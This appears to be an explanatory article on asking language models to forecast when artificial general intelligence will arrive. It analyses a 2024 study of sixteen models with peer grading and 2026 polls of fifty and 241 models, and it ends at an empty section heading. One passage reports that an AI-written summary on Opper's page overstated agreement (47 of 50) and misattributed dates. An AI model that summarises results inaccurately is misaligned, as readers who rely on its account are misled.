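# Asking language models for the probability and date of artificial general intelligence

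## How a language model produces a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. People disagree about exactly what counts as AGI and when it will arrive. For decades researchers have tried to estimate the date by surveying experts, collecting bets and extrapolating trends in computing power. More recently, people have begun to ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *AI Predicts AGI*, asked sixteen models in July 2024 and knew of no earlier study that had done so. The models readily give figures, such as a 12% chance by late 2030 or a date "around 2035".

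### Where the number comes from

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next token is to follow. Tokens are words, parts of words, numerals and punctuation marks. Developers first train the model on vast amounts of text, from which it learns which words typically follow each other, according to Lu's summary in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). They then fine-tune it by training it further on suitable responses to users' requests. The fine-tuned model still works one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, including what the model has just written.

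A probability in an answer is more of the same text. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to state their confidence, sets out the step at which the number appears. Suppose the answer has got as far as "Probability:". The model gives every candidate number i from 0 to 100 a score f_i, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into the chances q_i of writing each one:

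q_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Take just three candidates, "10", "15" and "20", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The chances come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%. It is easy to mix up two probabilities here. The 67% is the chance that the model writes "10"; the 10% is what the reader then learns about AGI. Put the same question again and the model may well write "15". (A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice.)

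Many models write out some reasoning first, and that reasoning then affects the scores. *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how a model's values shape its answers, reproduces one such passage. The model was asked how likely it is that AGI arrives before 2035 and does so mainly through the scaling of language models. It split this into two factors to multiply, the chance of AGI before 2035 and the chance of that route given AGI. For the first factor, it wrote that much depends on the definition, that forecasts on the website Metaculus had moved earlier, and that prediction markets often give AGI a meaningful probability. It then concluded that "reasonable estimates range from 30% to 60%". No calculation links the Metaculus dates to either number. The model produced the range as a plausible continuation of the text before it, which reads much like what a well-read person would write.

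One kind of number a model gives, a rating of its confidence in an answer it has just produced, apparently corresponds to something inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) studied these ratings, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. It found that a representation of confidence forms at the line break straight after the answer, before the model reaches the place where the rating goes. When the researchers transplanted the internal activity at that line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. The representation also carried information beyond the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, so the rating drew on some kind of self-assessment.

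Other work, however, suggests that a model's stated confidence may poorly reflect that assessment. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cases in which a simple classifier applied to a model's internal states could partly separate right answers from wrong ones, while the model's stated confidence did little better than chance. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes experiments suggesting that models state confidence by imitating how people express certainty in the training text.

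These findings concern a model's confidence in an answer that is already right or wrong, such as the capital of a country. A forecast of AGI is different because the probability is itself the answer, and the model has no stored fact to check it against. Kumaran and colleagues did not test forecasts, so their result does not show that "15% by 2030" reports the model's internal confidence. It is safer to say that the model generates a number that fits its training, the prompt (the whole text given to it) and whatever it has written so far.

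### Three ways of asking

Most AGI questions take one of three forms, and a single curve connects them. Let F(y) be the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of year y. F(y) starts near zero and never decreases as y increases.

A fixed-year question names the year and asks for the probability, which is one point on the curve, such as F(2030). For example, Davide and colleagues defined AGI as AI that can learn many different kinds of task and handle them at a level "comparable to human beings", and asked for the probability that it would occur by late 2030. Mistral Large answered 12%.

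A fixed-probability question names the probability, usually 50%, and asks for the year. Surveys of AI researchers have long used this form, and the same wording can be used in a prompt. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents how many years it would take until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was feasible. HLMI means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveyed researchers' combined answer for 50% was 2047.

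In the remaining form, the user asks for a best guess with an interval around it. A user of the AI Roundtable, a service on which Opper puts one question to many models, asked for midpoints and confidence intervals for several milestones. One was an AGI that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which a judge tries to unmask the machine), match professionals' knowledge and equal humans at programming and physical work. Qwen 3 235B answered 2035, with a 95% interval from 2030 to 2040. If the remaining 5% splits evenly between the two ends, F(2030) is 2.5% and F(2040) is 97.5%, which is a very confident forecast for this subject. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave the same three years but no percentage for the interval, so the reader cannot tell how confident the forecast is. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 2075 and no interval.

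In principle, anyone with a definite probability curve can answer consistently in any of these forms, but people do not. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found that asking about fixed years rather than fixed probabilities changed the answers to all its prediction questions. The researchers knew of no clear guidance on which gave better forecasts.

The question forms also differ in how they handle the possibility that AGI never arrives. A fixed-year question allows for it, since any chance of "never" lowers the probability that AGI arrives by that year. A fixed-probability question may have no answer, because a forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no 50% year. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, gave their human respondents a box marked "never" for this case. A request for a best guess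 and an interval usually has no such option, which encourages the model to answer as if AGI will arrive at some point.

### What a usable question contains

The AI Roundtable also shows how little people sometimes put into a prompt. In one debate, Opper gave six models a single sentence asking for the probability that AGI would be achieved by the end of 2026, including cases where its makers did not release it. The sentence did not define AGI, so the models had to supply their own definitions. Claude Opus 5 ended up giving two figures, 4–6% for a strict definition and 15–25% for a loose one. The sentence also did not say how to determine whether AGI had been achieved, which would be difficult for systems that the public cannot see.

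The prompt of Davide and colleagues is much fuller, and a forecaster could at least try to score the answers. It contains:

- a definition of AGI, about a paragraph long;
- resolution criteria, meaning the conditions under which the event counts as having happened (here three achievements, any one of which was enough, such as an AI system winning a journalism prize under a human pen name with unedited work);
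- a deadline, late 2030;
- today's date, 12 July 2024;
- an output format, a probability between 0% and 100%, with written reasoning and a statistical model behind it.

The definition conveys the idea of AGI, and the resolution criteria determine whether a system counts as AGI. Two reasonable judges could look at the same system in 2030 and disagree about whether it is "comparable to human beings", but they would find it easier to agree on whether an AI system had won a prize. However, a system might win the prize and still fall well short of general intelligence, in which case the model would have forecast something other than AGI.

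### Today's date and the training cutoff

A language model needs to be given today's date, which a human forecaster would already know. The model has no clock, and its training data contains little or nothing after a date called the training cutoff. Lu lists 30 September 2023 as the cutoff for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024, so that model's training data ended about ten months before its release. Some chat services add the date to the prompt without showing it to the user, but a request through a developer's interface may contain no date, and then the model has to guess how far off the deadline is.

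The guess went wrong in the debate about the end of 2026, which took place around the middle of that year, with roughly six months left. According to Claude Opus 5's answer, both Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 had framed the question as one about two years of progress. Claude's own correction, "roughly eleven months or fewer", was closer but still loose. Mistaking six months for two years makes the available time about four times too long, but the same error would hardly matter for a deadline in 2060.

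Stating the date corrects the model's arithmetic but doesn't tell it what happened between the cutoff and now, and a year of missing news is a lot in AI. The usual remedy is retrieval, which lets the model search the web or a news archive before it answers. Lu, who tested models on events other than AGI, gave them summaries of 30 news articles per question, from as far back as 60 days before the question opened. But a search for AGI dates also turns up other people's forecasts. Perplexity's model in the Opper debate cited Metaculus medians and market prices at length, then described its own 10% as a "natural compromise" between them.

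Cutoffs are also less sharp than the published dates suggest. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call them "more of a guideline than a guarantee". By default, GPT-4o showed no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

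### How to score a forecast

Two measures come up whenever anyone asks whether a forecaster is any good. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over N questions:

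Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f_i − o_i)²

A lower score is better, and squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In Lu's example, a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on each of two days, and it rains only on the first. The scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which average 0.41. (Lu prints 0.455, which is an arithmetic error.) If the forecaster had said 60% both times, the scores would have been 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

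Calibration and the Brier score can disagree about which forecaster is better. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks worse on calibration, since one of the five cardinals given 10% won, but the forecast is more useful and has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score (about 0.0085 against 0.0099).

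Both measures need outcomes. A forecast of AGI by late 2030 can be scored only when AGI arrives or the deadline passes. Until then o has no value, and the formula cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one. For other subjects, researchers avoid the wait by backtesting. They give the model only the information available at some past date and ask about events that have since been settled, but there is no past arrival of AGI to use in such a test.

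Knowing whether AGI arrived by the end of 2030 will not be enough to judge the models' forecasts. If it has not arrived, a model that said 3% will score 0.0009 and one that said 45% will score about 0.20, so the first will look far better. But an event with a 45% probability fails to happen more often than not, and a single outcome cannot show whether 45% was a sensible forecast. Asking sixteen models does not solve this, because they are all forecasting the same event. Human forecasters have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

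### Why people ask models anyway

Asking language models is appealing partly because it costs less than asking experts. Lu ran twelve models five times each on a main set of 334 questions, producing about 20,000 forecasts. The experts whom Metaculus paid to provide a human baseline covered 157 of those questions. Opper polled fifty models at once on AGI dates. Anyone can repeat such a poll a month later, or reword one sentence to see what changes, which is hard to do with a panel of busy researchers. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of forecasts about business ventures, adds that models can draw on far more information than any individual or organisation.

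The other reason is that the experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review, under human direction and fact-checking.) Even a model trained on everyone's arguments is probably not neutral, since its training text includes those same experts' forecasts.

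How much weight the answers deserve depends on how stable they are when the wording, settings or run changes, how they compare with human forecasts, and whether they add information to what people had already written.

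## The 2024 study that asked sixteen models about AGI by 2030

Davide and colleagues chose AGI as a hard test of reasoning because forecasting it draws on computer science, neuroscience and philosophy, and nobody can look up the right answer. They released their paper in December 2024 and revised it in April 2025. Each model wrote a forecast, and then every model graded all sixteen forecasts.

### The prompt

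The prompt asks the model to act as a superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record of predicting events, and to estimate the probability of AGI by late 2030. The definition of AGI that follows starts broad and becomes more demanding. Within a few lines, it requires AGI to perform "any intellectual task that a human can", work without constant oversight and improve itself.

For AGI to count as having arrived, one of three things had to happen by the deadline:

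- an AI system wins a journalism prize under a human pen name, with work that no human edited;
- an AI system discovers a novel and unexpected cancer treatment while collaborating with researchers who don't know it is an AI;
- an AI agent runs a multinational corporation for a full fiscal year without human intervention, makes record profits and introduces sustainability practices that its original programming did not include.

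A model that took the conditions literally was therefore forecasting whichever looked easiest.

The prompt gives the deadline and the current date, then ends with the sentence "Here's a base rate for this event: 1%". A base rate is how often similar events have happened, which forecasters use as a starting probability. The authors cite no source for the figure. They describe it elsewhere as the rate for AGI by late 2030, but the prompt omits that explanation, so the models could have interpreted it as 1% a year.

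The model then had to write "a paragraph to share with your team". This had to include comparisons with similar events, a thorough list of things that might speed up or block AGI, and a discussion of base rates and other people's forecasts. It also had to include a mathematical or statistical model that accounted for time, with a justification for each parameter. The whole answer could be up to 2,000 tokens long.

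To make the answers as diverse as possible, the authors set the temperature to 1 and left every possible token available. With these settings, a model samples its number according to the probabilities it has computed, so every estimate is partly random.

The researchers chose the models from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by having people compare pairs of answers. The paper describes the sixteen as the top of that ranking, but labels in its appendix seem to put one of them, Perplexity's pplx-70b-online, in 65th place. The set looks more like a selection of well-known models from fourteen developers.

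### The estimates

The table gives each model's estimate as Davide and colleagues report it, along with the method that the model named.

| Model | AGI by late 2030 | Method named |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-70b-online | 47.6% | Bayesian, starting from the 1% base rate |
| GPT-4o | 45% | Growth model with time-dependent variables |
| Yi-Large | 38% | Bayesian, starting from the 1% base rate |
| Llama 3 70B | 15% | Bayesian, with a modified log-normal distribution |
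| Mixtral 8x22B | 15% | Bayesian, starting from the 1% base rate |
| Qwen2 72B | 15% | Bayesian, starting from the 1% base rate |
| Command R+ | 15% | None |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.5% | Modified logistic curve |
| Mistral Large | 12% | Logistic growth curve |
| GLM-4 | 8% | Bayesian, starting from the 1% base rate |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.3% | Poisson regression |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.8% | Modified Gompertz curve |
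| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5% | Bayesian, starting from the 1% base rate |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5% | Bayesian, starting from the 1% base rate |
| DBRX | 3.5% | Bayesian, starting from the 1% base rate |
| Reka Core | 3% | Bayesian, starting from the 1% base rate |

The median estimate is 12.25%, the mean 15.7% and the standard deviation 14.1 percentage points. These figures describe the group rather badly, because thirteen models answered 15% or lower and the other three answered 38% or higher. Without those three, the mean would be 9.3% and the median 8%. Some of the estimates are also less precise than they look. Reka Core gave a range of 2–4%, which the authors converted to 3%, and four models answered exactly 15%, which suggests a tendency toward round numbers.

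In their abstract, Davide and colleagues give the median estimate as 12.5% and wrongly attribute the highest, 47.6%, to GPT-4o. The paper's tables show that pplx-70b-online gave the 47.6% estimate and GPT-4o gave 45%.

The mix-up matters because pplx-70b-online could search the web, a difference the authors don't mention. The highest estimate therefore came from a model that could read the latest news and forecasts. One model is too few to tell whether searching raised the estimate, and GPT-4o's estimate was within three points of the highest, apparently without searching.

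### How the models argued

The authors sorted the contents of the answers into themes. Every model listed things that could speed up or slow down AGI. The usual accelerators were better algorithms, more computing power and more investment, and the most common obstacles were ethical and regulatory constraints. Eight models allowed for unforeseen technical problems. Many drew historical parallels: four mentioned the internet and four nuclear energy, while Mixtral listed AI milestones from the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 to GPT-3 in 2020.

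Seven of the sixteen models cited other people's forecasts, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AGI would arrive in 2029. Phi-3 wrote that recent predictions ranged from about 2030 to 2045. The other nine models may also have relied on what humans had already published, without mentioning it.

Ten models called their method Bayesian. (This count follows the authors' table. In their text they name Gemma 2, one of the ten, as the model that specified no method.) Bayes' rule says how to change a probability in the light of evidence. In its simplest form it uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

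new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 than if it were not. Nine of the ten models started from the supplied 1% and ended with probabilities from 3% to 47.6%, which require ratios of about 3 to 90. The prompt contained no evidence for calculating a ratio, so each model had to supply its own.

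The growth curves have a similar problem. Logistic and Gompertz curves are S-shaped and describe how a technology spreads slowly, then fast, then slowly again. An analyst can forecast electric car sales by fitting such a curve to past sales. AGI has no past sales, so a model has to pick the curve's midpoint and steepness, and these choices largely determine the answer.

The name of a method therefore tells the reader very little about the estimate. A model may have worked through its formula and reported the result, or it may have written down a plausible number with a formula beside it. To tell these apart one would need the full answers, and the public files don't include them. The folder that Ercolani shared as *LLM_Score_Evaluator* holds the grades that the models gave one another and the code for analyzing them. (Leonardo Ercolani joined the study for the 2025 revision.)

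### The models grade one another

Davide and colleagues considered asking futurologists and professional forecasters to judge the answers, but decided to use the models themselves. A second prompt told each model that it was an independent expert and that the forecasts came from a panel of superforecasters. It had to mark each forecast from 1 to 5 on nine criteria:

- a well-documented rationale;
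- non-trivial comparisons with similar events;
- rich context, including catalysts and obstacles;
- discussion of the base rate;
- past events and other forecasts;
- unexpected breakthroughs;
- a suitable and sufficiently complex statistical model that accurately captures the likelihood of AGI;
- clear parameters;
- fair and reasonable values for those parameters.

Only the criterion about the statistical model relates to whether the probability is right, and the graders had no correct answer to check it against. The others mostly reward a thorough write-up, which can still contain a poor probability estimate.

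Each of the sixteen models graded all sixteen forecasts, including its own, on nine criteria, producing 2,304 marks. The marks were high, with an average of 4.21. Average marks for the forecasts ranged from 3.97 for Gemini 1.5 Pro's to 4.51 for pplx-70b-online's, a difference of just over half a point. The graders differed far more, with Gemini giving an average of 2.70 and DBRX 4.80. The raw scores also show that two graders each repeated one set of nine marks for twelve of the sixteen forecasts, so they probably weren't reading closely.

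The authors nevertheless report strong reliability, on the basis of an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.79. The ICC is the share of variation in a set of ratings that reflects real differences between the things rated and not noise. It runs from about 0, where the ratings are all noise, to 1. The paper contains four versions of it for the graders, and they give very different impressions:

| | One grader | Average of sixteen graders |
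|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.04 | 0.41 |

The headline figure, at the top right, is 0.799, which the paper shortens to 0.79. Consistency ignores how strict each grader is. If one model marks every forecast two points lower than another, the two are perfectly consistent. Absolute agreement requires the marks themselves to match, and Gemini and DBRX marked too differently for that.

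The difference between the columns comes from averaging. When k graders mark independently, the ICC of their average follows from the ICC of a single grader:

ICC of the average = k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁)

With k = 16 and ICC₁ = 0.199, this gives 0.80. Fifty graders of the same quality would reach 0.93, though no individual grader would be any better. The 0.79 means that another panel of sixteen similar models would probably produce a similar ranking. It doesn't mean that any one model is a dependable judge. For a user who asks a single chatbot to assess a forecast, the relevant column is the one with 0.20 and 0.04.

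A ranking can be repeatable and still wrong, since the graders may share a bias toward a certain kind of answer. The highest mark for any forecast on any criterion was 4.94, which pplx-70b-online received for rich context. That model can search the web, which gives it an obvious advantage on this criterion regardless of how good its final estimate is.

The study also compared the marks that models gave themselves with the marks they got from the others. DBRX gave itself 5.00 where the others gave it 4.22, and Gemini gave itself 2.44 where the others gave it 4.07. The paper calls the first self-preference and the second self-underestimation, but DBRX gave high marks to every model and Gemini gave low marks to every model, so most of the effect is not specific to how they marked themselves. Models with higher Arena scores also tended to mark themselves lower, but this too mostly reflects low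 marking in general, since the four models at the top of the Arena list gave the whole field an average of only 3.7.

### The claim of agreement with experts

According to the study, the models' estimates "closely align" with those of human experts. This claim compares the models' median of 12.25% with a figure of 10% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. The two figures are close, but they are answers to different questions.

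The researchers' 10% is for 2027 and the models' 12.25% is for late 2030. The researchers' combined forecast rises to 50% by 2047, so their figure for 2030 would be higher than 10%. A straight line between those two points gives 16%. That is fairly close to the models' median, but the two groups were forecasting different events. The researchers were asked about HLMI, which covers every task, whereas winning a journalism prize would have met the models' criterion for AGI. An easier target should get a higher probability, so similar numbers would suggest that the models were more pessimistic. The models, unlike the researchers, had also just been given a base rate of 1%.

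Davide and colleagues concede much of this. In the body of the paper, they write that judging the models against the experts "would not even be appropriate", because the prompt did not match the survey's instructions, and that they mention the experts only for context. Yet they present the models' alignment with the experts as a finding in the abstract and call it surprising in the discussion.

The median also doesn't show that only GLM-4, Mistral Large and Gemini were within three percentage points of the experts' 10%. With answers ranging from 3% to 47.6%, the median could be near almost any expert figure even if the models didn't agree with the experts or with each other.

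Later in the paper the authors give each forecast an "expert score" from 1 to 5. No expert awarded these scores. They come from a formula, which the appendix gives as computer code. For a model that answered p per cent, it amounts to:

score = 5 − 4 × |p − 12| / 35.6

The 12 is supposed to be the experts' 10%, adjusted for the later deadline. In the code it is Mistral Large's answer, so Mistral Large automatically ranks first. The 35.6 is the distance from 12 to the most extreme answer, pplx-70b-online's 47.6%, so that model scores exactly 1. The code then adds about 0.4 to each of the seven estimates below 10%, without explanation. This raises GLM-4 from 4.55 to 4.94, level with Gemini.

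Under this formula, any answer between roughly 3% and 21% scores at least 4, even without the additions. Thirteen of the sixteen models scored above 4, and the authors take this as "a good evaluation from the human expert panel". If pplx-70b-online had answered 90%, most of the other models' scores would have gone up, even with their forecasts unchanged.

The peer review and the expert scores had little in common. The forecast that the models rated highest, from pplx-70b-online, has the lowest expert score, and the one they rated lowest, from Gemini, has one of the highest. The two rankings put about 57% of all pairs of models in opposite orders, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings. The authors conclude that the models' judgments do not match those of human experts. A simpler explanation is that the grading criteria did not include closeness to an expert figure, so the graders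 didn't reward it.

### The "AGI benchmark"

Davide and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving some graders more weight than others. They first weighted graders by their scores on three existing benchmarks, but this hardly changed the ranking. Then they used a computer to search for weights that would bring the peer ranking as close as possible to the expert ranking. They tried more than ten search procedures, most of which gave nearly all the weight to a handful of graders. They preferred a solution that kept five graders: GLM-4, Llama 3, Phi-3, DBRX and pplx-70b-online. It cut the share of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders to 36%. When they left out GPT-4o and pplx-70b-online as outliers, they settled on seven graders.

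They rescaled the two sets of weights to look like Arena scores and named them AGI Bench16 and AGI Bench14, which they present as "specialized benchmarks for both AGI forecasting and evaluation". The benchmarks seem unsuited to either purpose. The search had up to sixteen weights to adjust and at most sixteen forecasts to fit, and the authors held back no forecasts to test the weights on. The target was the formula above, so a high score means that a model's marks helped to reproduce a ranking by distance from Mistral Large's answer. For example, pplx-70b-online is among the five preferred graders of AGI forecasts, even though its own forecast comes last on the scale that the benchmark was built to match.

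### One prompt and one answer per model

The estimates are the most useful part of the study, but only the model varied between them. Every model got the same definition, the same 1% base rate and the same temperature, so the study cannot show how sensitive the answers are to any of these. The 1% may have lowered all sixteen estimates, or the models may have mostly ignored it. The results fit either explanation, because no model answered without the 1%. Finding out would require changing one element of the prompt at a time and asking again.

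Each model also seems to have answered only once. The paper gives a single estimate per model and describes no repeats. *LLM evaluation scores* (2024), the public description of the dataset, describes one row per grading of a forecast and no column for repeated answers. *LLM's Scores Evaluation*, the app for analyzing the data, takes columns for the grader, the forecaster and the criteria, but none for repeats. At a temperature of 1, a model could have given a different number the second time, so the gaps between models in the table reflect both real differences and chance.

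Nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer models, and all sixteen of these are now more than two years old. The nearest later work is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk instead asked 241 models for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Each model answered five times, so Kauk could measure the random variation between runs. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the average of five, so nearly half of the variation among single answers was noise.

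That figure probably overstates the noise in the 2024 estimates. Kauk's models gave much more similar answers, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points against 14.1 in the 2024 study, and when real differences are small, the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of the total variation. Random sampling could easily explain the gap between Mistral Large's 12% and Llama's 15%, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between Reka Core's 3% and GPT-4o's 45%.

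Kauk also avoided the mismatch with the experts' question by copying that question word for word from the survey of AI researchers. But Kauk too used a single English prompt, and suggested that future studies test different wording.

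## Polls that put one question to many models

Two polls from 2026 covered far more models than the 2024 study. In the spring, a user of the AI Roundtable asked fifty models when AGI would arrive. In November, Kauk published the poll of 241 models on the risk of extinction. Its question does not involve AGI or a date, but it is the largest poll of models about the future of AI and an example of a more careful poll.

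### Fifty models on the date of AGI

This informal poll was run on the AI Roundtable, a public tool owned by Opper, a company that sells access to models from many developers. Wunderlich explains in *About the AI Roundtable* that each model gets the question on its own, with no standing instructions and no hint that other models are answering too. The user picks the models, up to fifty at a time according to the launch post, *Show HN*, and this user chose the full fifty. They were a mix of current models, outdated ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B.

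The user asked for a midpoint and an interval for each of three milestones:

- weak AGI, which can pass a classical five-minute Turing test, pass a university exam and finish video games it has never seen before;
- AGI, which can pass the two-hour adversarial test and at least match humans at programming, physical work and professional knowledge;
- superintelligence, which exceeds humans in virtually all domains, makes Nobel-level discoveries and could beat humans at sports if it controlled an android.

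The user also promised to come back and check.

The headline answer on Opper's page is weak AGI by 2028, AGI by 2038 and superintelligence by 2050, and the page notes that 47 of 50 models agreed. Another language model writes these summaries after reading all the answers, and this one is slightly inaccurate. The median midpoints are 2029, 2040 and 2055 (taking the middle of the range where a model gave no midpoint). Only four models gave 2038 for AGI, and the midpoints run from 2031.5 to 2075, so it is unclear what the 47 agreed on. The summary also attributes an AGI date of 2040 to GPT-5 and Mistral Large, which answered 2034.5 and 2042.

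The table lists twelve of the fifty, ordered from the latest AGI date to the earliest. A percentage after an interval is the model's confidence in that interval.

| Model | Weak AGI | AGI | Interval for AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2050 | 2075 | None | 2100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2040 | 2060 | 2050–2070 | 2080 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2037 | 2055 | 2040–2070 | 2099 |
| GPT-4o | 2030–2035 | 2045–2055 | None | 2065–2080 |
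| Grok 3 | 2030 | 2045 | 2035–2060 | 2070 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2029 | 2042 | 2035–2060 (90%) | 2047 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 2029 | 2042 | 2035–2055 (80%) | 2065 |
| o3 | 2028 | 2036 | 2028–2055 (90%) | 2048 |
| GPT-5 | 2027.5 | 2034.5 | 2029–2045 (80%) | 2048.5 |
| Sonar Pro | 2028 | 2033 | 2030–2036 (80%) | 2036 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 2032 | 2029–2038 (80%) | 2040 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2026.5 | 2031.5 | 2028–2035 | 2037 |

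The models used "midpoint" in different senses. Some gave the halfway point of the interval, such as Grok 4.20's 2031.5, which is the average of 2028 and 2035. Others gave a median, the year by which they put the chance at 50%, with an interval that stretched further on the late side. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, answered 2032 with a 90% interval of 2027–2045, whose halfway point is 2036. Two models with the same forecast could therefore report midpoints four years apart.

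At least some of the intervals are too narrow. Kimi K2.5 gave a 95% interval of 2029–2036 for the arrival of AGI, while Llama 3.3 70B gave 2045–2060. These intervals don't overlap, so at least one must be wrong, and both may well be.

### Newer models mostly give earlier dates

Opper's page doesn't give release dates, but version numbers show the order of each developer's models. For seven of the nine developers with more than one version number in the poll, the newest version gave an earlier AGI date than the oldest. The pattern is clearest for xAI and Google. Their five models from the Grok 3 and Gemini 2 generations answered between 2042 and 2049, and their six from the Grok 4 and Gemini 3 generations answered between 2031.5 and 2035. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave 2060, and its successor, Haiku 4.5, gave 2040.

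The exceptions are DeepSeek and GLM, whose newer versions gave dates two to two and a half years later. OpenAI's models fit the pattern only through GPT-5. Their dates fell unevenly from 2075 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2034.5 for GPT-5, but the later models gave 2038 (GPT-5.1), 2033 (GPT-5.2), 2042 (GPT-5.3 Codex) and 2038 (GPT-5.4). Codex is OpenAI's line of programming models, which might be related to its late date, but one answer isn't enough to tell.

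The effect of a model's age is also hard to separate from the effect of its size. Seven of the labels give the model's size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The five models with up to 120 billion all gave dates of 2050 or later, and the two with more than 200 billion gave 2034 and 2035. Both of the larger models are Qwen models, and one is from the same generation as Qwen 3 32B, which gave a date twenty years later. But GPT-4o Mini and Grok 3 Mini gave slightly earlier dates than their full-sized versions. Size probably accounts for some of the spread, but it can't explain why Grok's and Gemini's dates moved so far between generations of mostly large models.

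One plausible explanation is that newer models were trained on newer forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. A model whose training text includes more of the later forecasts would tend to give an earlier date, even without any independent analysis of the question.

Another possibility is that newer models' training data covers more capable AI systems. The models' written reasons offer little support for this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which put AGI at 2032, named GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as "current frontier models", and many of the models that gave much later dates also cited GPT-4. Models with early and late dates mostly argued that AI is close to the required level in language and programming but further from it in robotics. However, the written reasons may not be what produced the dates.

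Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon" in human forecasts, a tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever someone asks, though the evidence for it comes from a limited dataset. If models simply copied this tendency and counted from the end of their training data, older models would give earlier dates, which would work against the pattern.

### Models that think it is 2023

The question did not include today's date, and many models assumed an earlier one. Grok 4 gave its knowledge cutoff as 2023 and forecast from that year. DeepSeek V3.2 extrapolated "from 2024 trends", and Claude Sonnet 4 took early 2025 as the present. Other answers only implied an earlier date. Claude Haiku 4.5 expected weak AGI in 2030 and described that as six to eight years away, which puts the present between 2022 and 2024. GLM 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast both gave 90% intervals for weak AGI that began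 in 2024, with a midpoint of 2026.

The mistake can make a date too early or too late. If a model treats AGI as ten years away and the present as 2023, it answers 2033 when it should answer 2036. But a model that forecasts from 2023 leaves out about three years of progress, which could make its date too late. The poll cannot show which effect is larger, because nobody asked the same models again with the current date included.

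Sonar Pro, Perplexity's model, avoided this problem by searching the web. It took its dates largely from Metaculus. According to its answer, the site's forecast was 19 November 2027 for "weakly general AI", which Sonar Pro rounded up to 2028, and August 2033 for strong AGI, so it answered 2033. For superintelligence it found a forecast of 32.6 months after weak AGI, which would mean 2030. It answered 2036, which is about 32.6 months after the date for strong AGI. Its AGI date therefore repeats a human forecast, and counting it separately from Metaculus would count that forecast twice.

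At least seven other models mentioned surveys, Metaculus or expert forecasts, apparently from memory and not always correctly. Mistral Medium gave 2047 as the median from the 2022 survey of AI researchers, but that figure comes from the 2023 survey.

### One answer each, and some unclear labels

Opper's *AI Roundtable* page describes a poll as a single round in which every model answers once. Wunderlich had earlier asked 53 models a trick question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and ran it ten times on each model after noticing that people who tried it got different results. The AGI poll shows no sign of repeated runs, so nobody knows how much a given model's date would change on a second attempt.

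Four answers are labelled "Claude Opus 4", and their AGI dates are 2032, 2032, 2035 and 2037. They may come from successive versions that the page doesn't tell apart, since a Claude Opus 4.6 appears in other Roundtable polls. If all four came from one model, its dates varied by five years through chance alone, which is more than the difference between many of the models. Two answers labelled "Mistral Small" both gave 2050.

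### The same models in smaller polls

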